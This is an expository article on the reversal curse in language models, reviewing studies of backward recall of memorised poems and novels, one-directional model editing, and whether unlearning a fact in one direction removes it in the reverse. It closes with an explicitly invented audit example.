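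These analyses are much weaker evidence than the masking experiments. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and a linear probe cannot detect a more complex mapping, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The different answers to the two queries could also explain the distance between their patterns. Coda-Forno and colleagues also interpret the two analyses inconsistently, concluding from the distances that masked fine-tuning groups facts more strongly by their source, but from the probes that the masked model does.

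Storing two entries per fact is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' theory of shared storage, which also contains two entries. The model uses one number, Y(A, B), to recall A from B whether the blank comes before or after B, so the two word orders share that entry. Recalling B from A requires a different number, Y(B, A). Masked training can strengthen both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B.

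Guo and colleagues found that either entity can serve as a key in masked diffusion models. They also report that earlier editing methods changed diffusion models' answers in one direction but not in the reverse, which would be expected if each direction has its own entry.

The available evidence therefore suggests that bidirectional training stores each direction of a fact separately, rather than storing the fact once in a form that can be read from both ends. Its practical advantage over training on reversed text is that random masking covers both directions without anyone having to find the facts or write their reversals. But the model still needs training in both directions for each new fact. If later fine-tuning hides only the answers, as in the second stage of He and colleagues' experiment, even a masked diffusion model may learn new facts in only one direction.

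## Can a model say what came before a memorised line?

Language models also memorise some texts word for word, such as poems, songs and passages from novels. These texts give a simpler test of direction than facts do, because writers may state a fact with the names in different orders, while almost every copy of *Pride and Prejudice* has its sentences in the same order.

Three tasks require a model to go backwards through such a text:

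- *Preceding line:* the model sees a line and has to produce the one before it.
- *Missing beginning:* the model sees the end of a phrase and has to fill in the start.
- *Backward recitation:* the model has to recite a whole sequence from end to start, such as the alphabet from Z to A.

Reciting a short sequence backwards is a poor test of what a model's weights contain, because the model can write out the alphabet normally and then copy it in reverse, or it may have memorised the reversed alphabet as a separate sequence. With a poem that nobody prints backwards, the model has to find the preceding line repeatedly, and errors build up quickly. If a model found each preceding line 34 per cent of the time, independently, it would get from the fourth line back to the first about 4 per cent of the time.

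### Novels, couplets and idioms

Between June and September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Jane Austen's six novels. They chose pairs of consecutive sentences, each 50 to 300 characters long. They gave each model the book's title and one of the sentences, and asked for the sentence before or after. They also tested the models on 233 well-known Chinese couplets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

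| Text | GPT-3.5, next | GPT-3.5, preceding | GPT-4, next | GPT-4, preceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* (2,873 pairs) | 14.4 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 0.8 |
| The other five novels | 4.3–7.2 | 0.07–0.8 | 31.7–42.7 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Chinese couplets (233 pairs) | 33.0 | 2.1 | 66.5 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 was more than four times as good as GPT-3.5 at continuing *Pride and Prejudice*, but hardly any better at giving the previous sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried Shakespeare's sonnets and less common Chinese poems, but left them out because the models did poorly even at giving the next line.

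The missing-beginning task used 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms, such as one that means "point at a deer and call it a horse". One character was hidden at a time, and the model had to supply it.

| Hidden character | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Second | 29.5% | 36.1% |
| Third | 32.0% | 76.7% |
| Fourth | 56.7% | 90.6% |

The prompt always showed the other three characters, yet accuracy rose with the number of characters before the gap. Some positions may be easier to guess because idioms reuse certain characters, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The score for the first character is still much higher than for preceding sentences, probably because the model has to produce only one character and the other three narrow the choice.

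These models are now more than three years old. In a later version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 405B still failed on their examples in October 2024, as did Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 afterwards, but they give no new accuracies. Newer work on memorised verse does not always test the reverse direction. For example, *GhazalBench* (2026) gives models the first verse of a Persian or Shakespearean couplet and varies the hints about the second, so models always recall the later verse.

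### Why the preceding line has no cue

When an autoregressive model trains on a poem, it learns to predict each line from the lines before it. No training step rewards the model for producing the second line after the third. Training makes the fourth line very likely there, so a model asked what came before the third line may give the fourth instead of the second.

*RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure with the US national anthem. GPT-4 could correctly continue "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" with "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". But when asked which line comes before the second of these, it consistently gave wrong answers, such as the line about the ramparts from earlier in the same verse. It had apparently recognised the song but could not locate the right line. Llama-3 405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had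 the same problem, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or a process of elimination did not solve it.

As with names, a model could in principle use its forward knowledge to find the preceding line, but only if it had a short list of candidate lines to compare.

### Reciting forwards to look back

A model that has memorised the poem can produce such a list by reciting it. Nwadike and colleagues first ask the model for the lines surrounding the given line, then ask it to pick the preceding line from its output. The model recalls the text in its normal order and then reads the answer from its own prompt, so neither step requires reverse recall. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, this method worked on all 50 well-known texts in their collection, which included nursery rhymes, songs and speeches.

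The model still has to get from the given line to an earlier point in the text. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that it can do this through repeated phrases, which they call *cycle tokens*. For example, the phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the anthem. Text that quotes a late line may go on to mention the title, and the title can lead the model back to the beginning.

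They demonstrated the idea with a two-layer transformer that memorised 100 sequences of numbers, such as

79, 155, 264, 79

The model got from the third number, 264, back to the second, 155, but only by taking forward steps it had seen in training, from 264 to 79 and from 79 to 155. When n different numbers could follow the repeated one, the model picked the required number about 1/n of the time. A poem's title can likewise lead to several passages, so it helps to ask for all the surrounding lines before choosing one.

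The experiment shows that such loops can work, but not that they explain GPT-4o's answers. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's recall to particular phrases in its training data would take further work. They also chose famous texts, so the perfect score may not carry over to texts that a model knows less well. Reciting a long passage is much harder. If GPT-4 had an independent 65.9 per cent chance of giving each next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* correctly, it would get five in a row right only about 12 per cent of the time.

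A model can reach the preceding line in fewer steps if the text is numbered. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could often give the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the verse number first. Given the text of Genesis 15:18, it could recall the number, subtract one and recite 15:17. This works because the number sometimes comes before a verse in the training text and sometimes after it, so both recall steps follow an order the model has seen. For the same reason, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents.

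The workaround shows that the preceding line is in the weights and that the model can produce it from an earlier cue. This is stronger evidence than a correct multiple-choice answer, because the model writes the line without being shown it. But it does not show that the weights directly link the later line to the earlier one. The method also needs a title, a number or some other cue for recalling the text, and an isolated fact may not have one.

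### LLaDA and Chinese poems

Masked training can give a model direct practice at predicting an earlier line from a later one. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced LLaDA, tested this with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. The models had no extra training for the task.

| Model | Next line | Preceding line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
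| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

A revision from October 2025 gives LLaDA slightly higher scores, 51.8 per cent for the next line and 45.6 per cent for the preceding line, with almost the same gap. LLaDA was the best of the three at giving the preceding line, but its gap is smaller than GPT-4o's mostly because it did worse on the next line. That lower score accounts for about 34 of the 42 points between their gaps, and LLaDA's higher score on the preceding line accounts for the other 8.

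The low forward score may reflect the amount of training more than the method. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. With more data, it might do better in both directions, or the gap between them might widen as its forward recall improved. Finding out would require training a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same text, and the researchers had the resources for such comparisons only at a smaller scale. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a successor to LLaDA does substantially better on general benchmarks.

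The original paper's claim that LLaDA "effectively addresses" the reversal curse is too strong. The result applies to famous poems that probably appeared many times in LLaDA's training with different words hidden. When He and colleagues trained LLaDA on new facts about companies, mostly by hiding only the answers, it almost never answered the reverse questions correctly.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also did much better at giving the preceding line than GPT-4 had in 2023. The two tests used different sets of poems, so the difference in scores does not measure progress. Popular couplets may also appear in reverse order in some training texts, such as quizzes that quote the second line and ask for the first.

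### Is text harder to predict backwards?

The models' poor backward recall could be partly because text is much harder to predict from end to start. If so, a model would struggle with preceding lines even if it had practised them. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) tested this in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* by training pairs of models that differed only in direction, with one predicting the next token and the other the previous one.

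The table gives the loss on held-out text for GPT-2-style models with 405 million weights.

| Language | Forward loss | Backward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% |

On average, the backward model gave the correct token about 2 per cent less probability than the forward model in English and 7 per cent less in French. The forward models also had a small advantage in the other languages tested. This advantage tended to grow with model size and context length. The results stayed the same when the researchers built the tokeniser from reversed text, so the tokeniser did not cause the difference.

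Perfect models would have the same loss in both directions, since both factorizations give a text the same total probability. The difference must therefore come from how hard each direction is to learn or compute. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with sequences that list two prime numbers followed by their product. A forward model has to multiply the primes, while a backward model has to recover them from the product, which is much harder. The lowest possible loss was 17.6 nats per sequence, but the forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model about 30. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that natural language may contain milder cases of this asymmetry.

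*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the training objective has no preferred direction, which would explain why models trained on reversed text do about as well as those trained on forward text. This symmetry does not extend to a model already trained in one direction. It also does not guarantee that both directions are equally easy to learn, and forward models do have a small but consistent advantage.

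A difference in loss of less than 3 per cent is far too small to explain why GPT-4's accuracy on *Pride and Prejudice* fell from 65.9 to 0.8 per cent. The order of training explains the drop much better. A model trained on reversed text should therefore recall the preceding line easily and the next line with difficulty, although Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test recall of memorised lines.

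### Do people have the same problem?

People also find it harder to go backwards, though they do far better than chance. Most can name the letter before Q, but they usually take longer than they do for the letter after it, and many run through part of the alphabet to find it. Doing so is much like asking a model for the surrounding lines first.

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to predict the letters of a text both forwards and backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that backward prediction felt much harder to the participants, but their scores were only slightly worse. However, this is evidence about predicting text rather than recalling a memorised passage.

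In another familiar test, people repeat a list of digits in reverse just after hearing it. This measures short-term memory, so the closest equivalent for a language model is reversing text in its prompt, which models do well. A better comparison with facts stored in the weights would use poems or phrases people learned long ago.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the average Chinese person with a middle-school education could supply the first character of more than 80 per cent of the idioms they gave GPT-4, which managed 17.6 per cent. They did not test this estimate, and they accept that reverse search can be hard for people too; few readers, for example, could give the sentence before a random one in *Pride and Prejudice*. Berglund and colleagues also assume that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer the reverse question, but they leave open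 whether people have some form of the reversal curse.

A person can recite a poem silently before answering, so a fair comparison between people and models should also let the model write the poem out first.

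## Does editing or unlearning a fact in one direction reach the other?

If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, changing one should leave the other unchanged. This matters for two ways of altering a trained model without retraining it. *Model editing* replaces one stored fact, such as an outdated one, with another. *Unlearning* removes private, copyrighted or dangerous facts and is meant to preserve the model's other knowledge.

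Editing and unlearning usually work on one question at a time. ROME's rank-one update writes a new value under a key computed from the source. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the answer to be forgotten. In the table of logits, gradient ascent on "A B" lowers the entry for B in row A and leaves row B unchanged. A model that knew a fact in both directions should therefore still give the old answer to the reverse query.

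### Edits in one direction

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to test whether editing a fact in one direction also changes it in the other. The paper is an earlier version of the one by Xu and colleagues that classified relations by their number of answers, and its first author is not the Ma who studied identity sentences. BAKE consists of 7,878 false edits, such as changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". After this edit, the model should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England" and answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England.

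The forward query succeeds if "England" is more probable than "France" after the edit, and the reverse query succeeds if "Paris" is more probable than "London". BAKE includes only edits for which the old reverse answer was more probable beforehand, so the reverse score starts at zero. In a second reverse test, the model must answer yes or no to whether the capital of England is Paris. The table gives the percentage of successes for LLaMA-2 7B on the 4,694 edits that allow both tests.

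| Editing method | Forward | Reverse, question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.7 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| MEND (a second network adjusts the gradient) | 91.1 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| KN (changes selected neurons) | 46.6 | 12.7 | 36.7 |
| MEMIT (spreads edits over several layers) | 99.9 | 0.1 | 30.1 |
| ROME | 99.7 | 0.3 | 40.8 |

An edited model can thus place Paris in England and still name London as England's capital. This test is harder than an ordinary reverse query because the new answer has to become more probable than a well-established old one. But Ma and colleagues also measured the new answer's probability on its own, and in LLaMA-2 it stayed the same or fell, so the edits had not created even a weak reverse link that the old answer might have hidden.

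KN's higher score on reverse questions, most notably 41.1 per cent on GPT-J, probably reflects damage to the old facts more than knowledge of the new ones. Its forward score on GPT-J was only 39 per cent, so it had not reliably installed the new facts. In LLaMA-2, KN made both the old and new reverse answers less probable and narrowed the gap between them.

The yes-or-no scores are also hard to interpret. The question contains both names, so a model could recognise the new fact using its forward entry. Guo and colleagues, in their work on factual access states, also note that BAKE's selection of edits guarantees a starting score of zero on the reverse questions but not on the yes-or-no questions. They measured starting scores of 30.6 and 18.2 per cent on the yes-or-no questions for two diffusion models. Some of ROME's 40.8 per cent may therefore come from a tendency to answer yes.

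### BIRD

Ma and colleagues tried to fix the problem with *BIRD* (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship Modeling), which changes how ROME chooses the value to write. It borrows the idea from word vectors that a relation is a step from one entity to another. Let R be the model's vector for a piece of text, s the subject, o* the new object, r the relation and r⁻¹ its inverse. BIRD tries to make two distances small:

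‖R(s) + R(r) − R(o*)‖ and ‖R(o*) + R(r⁻¹) − R(s)‖

It also tries to make the corresponding distances for the old object large. The complete loss is

L_ROME + α [ L₁ + L₂ − β(L₃ + L₄) ]

where L₁ and L₂ are the distances for the new object, L₃ and L₄ are those for the old one, and α and β set their importance.

The gains were small. On LLaMA-2, the yes-or-no score rose from 40.8 to 42.7 per cent. The score on reverse questions stayed at 0.3 per cent on LLaMA-2 and fell slightly on two of the four models tested.

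This follows from the design, because all four distances affect only the value that ROME writes under the subject's key. They can move the vector for Paris closer to the vector for England, but they don't create an entry that "England" would trigger. The first two distances can also reach zero together only if R(r⁻¹) is the exact negative of R(r), the same doubtful assumption that the theorem about identity examples depends on. Edits spread more easily in the small models where Kim and colleagues found a bilinear structure.

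### Where a diffusion model looks up a fact

Masked diffusion models offer another way to study the problem, because either entity can be visible while the other is hidden. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo and colleagues adapted causal tracing to these models. (They are not the Guo and colleagues who shuffled phrases.) Their clean run hides the object, and their corrupted run hides both the subject and the object. They then restore saved vectors and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

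effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

An effect of 1 means the restored vectors bring back the whole answer. In LLaDA-8B, restoring the first attention layer at the subject's tokens had an effect of 0.24, and restoring the next eight feed-forward layers had an effect of 0.78. Restoring both had an effect of 0.94.

The first attention layer mainly adds the wording of the relation to the subject's vector. When the researchers let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation's words in that layer, 84 per cent of the layer's effect remained, with a standard error of about 18 points. When these tokens could attend only to one another, 21 per cent remained. The next feed-forward layers therefore look up the subject and relation together, such as "Paris" with "is the capital of". Guo and colleagues call this combined vector the *factual access state*. It depends on the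 visible entity, the wording of the relation and the direction of the query.

They then showed the object and hid the subject. The object's position now had the large early effect, at about 0.9 in the feed-forward layers. This is close to the missing test of retrieval from the object, but it was done in a diffusion model. With the subject visible, Dream-7B showed a broadly similar pattern, except that its early attention effect extended over the first six layers instead of just one.

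A search experiment gives evidence that the relation helps select the fact. The researchers used the access state to search 5,528 short fact cards, four for each entity. When they removed the relation's contribution in the first attention layer, the search still found the right entity every time but chose among its four facts at random. When they kept that contribution and used vectors from a deeper layer, the search found both required cards for 38 to 42 per cent of questions in which two entities appeared next to their relations. Other search methods found both cards for at most 3 per cent.

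### Writing both directions from one statement

The access state changes with the wording and direction of a question, so an edit written under one state may miss the others. *Multi-View Edit*, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, turns one statement into many partly hidden versions. For the edit about Paris, these could include:

- "Paris is the capital of [blank]"
- "According to records, Paris is the capital of [blank]"
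- "Paris [blank] the [blank] of [blank]"
- "[blank] is the capital of England"

The method searches for a single value that produces "England" in all the forward versions and writes it under the average of those versions' keys. It then does the same for the reverse versions, where the key comes from "England" and the value has to produce "Paris", so one sentence supplies at least two entries.

In the analysis of ROME, s is the strength with which another key triggers a new entry, and it should be small for a reverse query. Guo and colleagues measured s on 1,000 edits in LLaDA, using the average key instead of a single key. With only a forward entry, s averaged 0.08 on reverse questions. Adding a reverse entry raised it to 0.56, and hiding parts of the relation's wording raised it to 0.61. For prompts about other subjects, s was only 0.03.

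The table shows the results on BAKE in per cent.

| Edit | LLaDA, question | LLaDA, yes or no | Dream, question | Dream, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 18.2 |
| Forward entry only | 22.5 | 38.9 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Both entries, relation visible | 42.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 44.1 |
| Both entries, relation partly hidden | 63.2 | 55.6 | 83.6 | 55.8 |

The second row matters most for the question of storage. Both models can read text in either direction, and the forward edit succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but performance on the reverse question did not change. It improved only with a separate reverse entry. Hiding parts of the relation then helped further, and not just by producing more versions of the statement, since it still raised LLaDA's score from 42 to 63.8 per cent when each condition had 14 versions.

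Guo and colleagues compare these gains with published results for ROME, MEMIT and BIRD on GPT-J and LLaMA-2, where gains on reverse questions were less than three points. The comparison makes diffusion models look better than they are, because those methods write only a forward entry, and diffusion models also gained essentially nothing from a forward entry alone. A fairer comparison would give an autoregressive model a second ROME edit, written under the other entity's key.

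The new answer also only has to outrank the old one to count towards the 63.2 and 83.6 per cent, so these scores do not measure free recall. When the models wrote their own answers on a different benchmark, QAEdit, editing made 32.5 per cent of LLaDA's previously wrong answers and 44.6 per cent of Dream's at least partly correct. Those figures fell to 25.5 and 39.3 per cent when the questions were reworded. QAEdit does not separate forward from reverse queries, so it is uncertain how well the models can freely recall an edited fact in reverse.

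### Unlearning and implied facts

The most common unlearning methods also train on a question and its answer. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. For a question x and an answer y, its loss is

L = −log σ(−βh), with h = log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

where p₀ is the original model's probability and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The push against the answer is proportional to βσ(βh). It starts at β/2 and fades as the answer becomes less probable, which helps to protect the rest of the model. But the loss contains only the probability of the target given the source. Nothing in it directly lowers the probability of the source given the target.

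Early tests of whether an unlearned fact survives elsewhere in a model focused on logical deduction. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines a fact as *deeply unlearned* only if it cannot be deduced from the facts the model retains. If a model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, the unlearned fact is easy to reconstruct.

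In one study, researchers taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships one at a time. They scored each method on the share of the necessary facts it removed and the share of other facts that survived. No method reached 80 per cent on both. Some of the 48 rules of deduction were simple inverses, such as "if A is B's mother, then B is A's child". But the test questions named both people and asked how they were related, so they did not test whether a model could recall either name.

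*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) included reverse queries among its nine kinds of adversarial prompts about 200 famous people. Together, these prompts drew out more supposedly removed knowledge than ordinary questions did, but the combined result does not isolate the effect of direction.

Newer work continues to study deduction. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses six forms of logical inference, including one that substitutes one name for another. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls deep unlearning a "reverse" problem, but it means tracing a fact back to its supporting premises. A model could pass a deduction test and still reveal the fact when the question starts from the other entity.

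### Unlearning by direction

Two benchmarks from 2026 test the effect of direction more directly. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained models to forget facts from the Wikidata database using only direct questions, and kept inverse questions for the test. The table converts their scores to the percentage of the expected answer's words that the model still produced in the right order, so lower numbers mean more forgetting. Their own method, *NEDS*, combines NPO with training that protects related facts.

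| Model and method | Direct, before | Direct, after | Inverse, before | Inverse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, gradient ascent | 92.6 | 76.5 | 90.4 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, NPO | 92.6 | 36.5 | 90.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, NEDS | 92.6 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 27.5 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 74.7 | 1.5 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 74.7 | 0.8 | 63.6 | 27.0 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 74.7 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 43.8 |

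Gradient ascent on Mistral is the clearest case of one-directional forgetting, because it removed almost all the direct answers and left the inverse answers intact. But NPO and NEDS also removed much of Mistral's inverse knowledge without training on any inverse question. General damage does not explain this, because Mistral did slightly better on facts it was supposed to keep. Unlearning a fact in one direction can therefore weaken it in the other, possibly because these methods change weights that both queries use, even if the model stores each direction separately.

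In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap with some methods. They used their benchmark, SUITE, to test whether Llama-3.2 3B had forgotten 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. One direct question is how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart, and the reverse is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its reworded questions gets the model to state it.

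The researchers first trained the model to forget using an older set of direct questions about the facts, then using SUITE's training set, which has questions in both directions. The table gives the percentage of facts the model retained. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the unwanted topic in a random direction, PDU trains the model to forget while limiting the loss of other knowledge, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the facts to keep.

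| Method | Older set, direct | Older set, reverse | SUITE, direct | SUITE, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 12 | 24 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 8 | 96 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

With the older set, RMU would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on direct questions, even though the model still answered every reverse question. Training on both directions solved the problem for NPO but not for RMU. SUITE also has more varied examples of what to keep, so the reverse questions may not explain all of the improvement.

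The reverse scores need some caution because every reverse question asks for the same topic. A model that retains only the link between Challenger and a famous shuttle disaster could guess many of the answers. An unlearning method could also pass the whole reverse test by suppressing one name. GradDiff's low reverse score with the older set came with a drop in accuracy on the facts to be kept, from 51 to 24 per cent.

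These benchmarks show that a model can lose a fact in one direction and keep it in the other. The surviving answers may come from separate entries, but this is an inference because neither benchmark controls the order in which the model first learned the facts. The inference is consistent with the forward-only edits in diffusion models and with evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models trained with masking store the two directions separately. The spillover in Mistral shows that unlearning a fact in one direction can still affect the other, even if the two are stored separately.

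### An invented audit

Suppose a developer has to make a language model forget 1,000 facts, each linking an author's pen name to their real name. The training text usually gave the pen name first. Before unlearning, the model gives the real name for 80 per cent of the pen names, and the pen name for 30 per cent of the real names. The developer then trains the model to stop answering questions that start from a pen name.

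| Invented case | Forward recall | Reverse recall | Test used | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before unlearning | 80% | 30% | Both directions | Most links are known |
| First model, after unlearning | 2% | 30% | Forward only | Almost everything is gone |
| Second model, no unlearning | 80% | 1% | Reverse only | The links were hardly learned |

In a forward-only test of the first model, the number of exposed links falls from 800 to 20, a success rate of 97.5 per cent. But someone who starts from the real names can still obtain 300 pen names. In total, between 300 and 320 links remain exposed, depending on how many of the 20 are also among the 300. Averaging the scores for the two directions would give 16 per cent, about half the true share of exposed links. The audit should count every link that can be recovered in at least one direction.

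An auditor could make the opposite error with the second model. This model's training text always gave the pen name first, and nobody has tried to remove anything. The auditor might start from the real names, because worried authors would supply those. The test would find only 10 of the 1,000 links, although the model reveals 800 when given the pen names.

An auditor rarely knows the order in which a model learned a fact, so they can't tell which question is the forward one. They can solve this in practice by asking about each fact twice, once starting from each entity.

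Each direction also needs a test of recognition as well as free recall. A model that no longer volunteers a name may still confirm it for someone who already suspects the answer. With four options, a model that recognises a share k of the facts and guesses the rest will score

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 55 per cent would therefore mean that the model still recognises about 40 per cent of the links, even if it produces almost none of them. Yes-or-no questions need false pairs as well as true ones, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would get a perfect score. Running the same tests before unlearning provides a baseline, and questions about unrelated authors can show whether the model has lost the links or become worse at answering questions in general.

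Low scores on all of these tests would not prove that the information is gone from the weights. Knowledge that seems to be gone can resurface when someone rephrases a question or asks indirectly, so an audit can show only that the questions it used failed to elicit the information.
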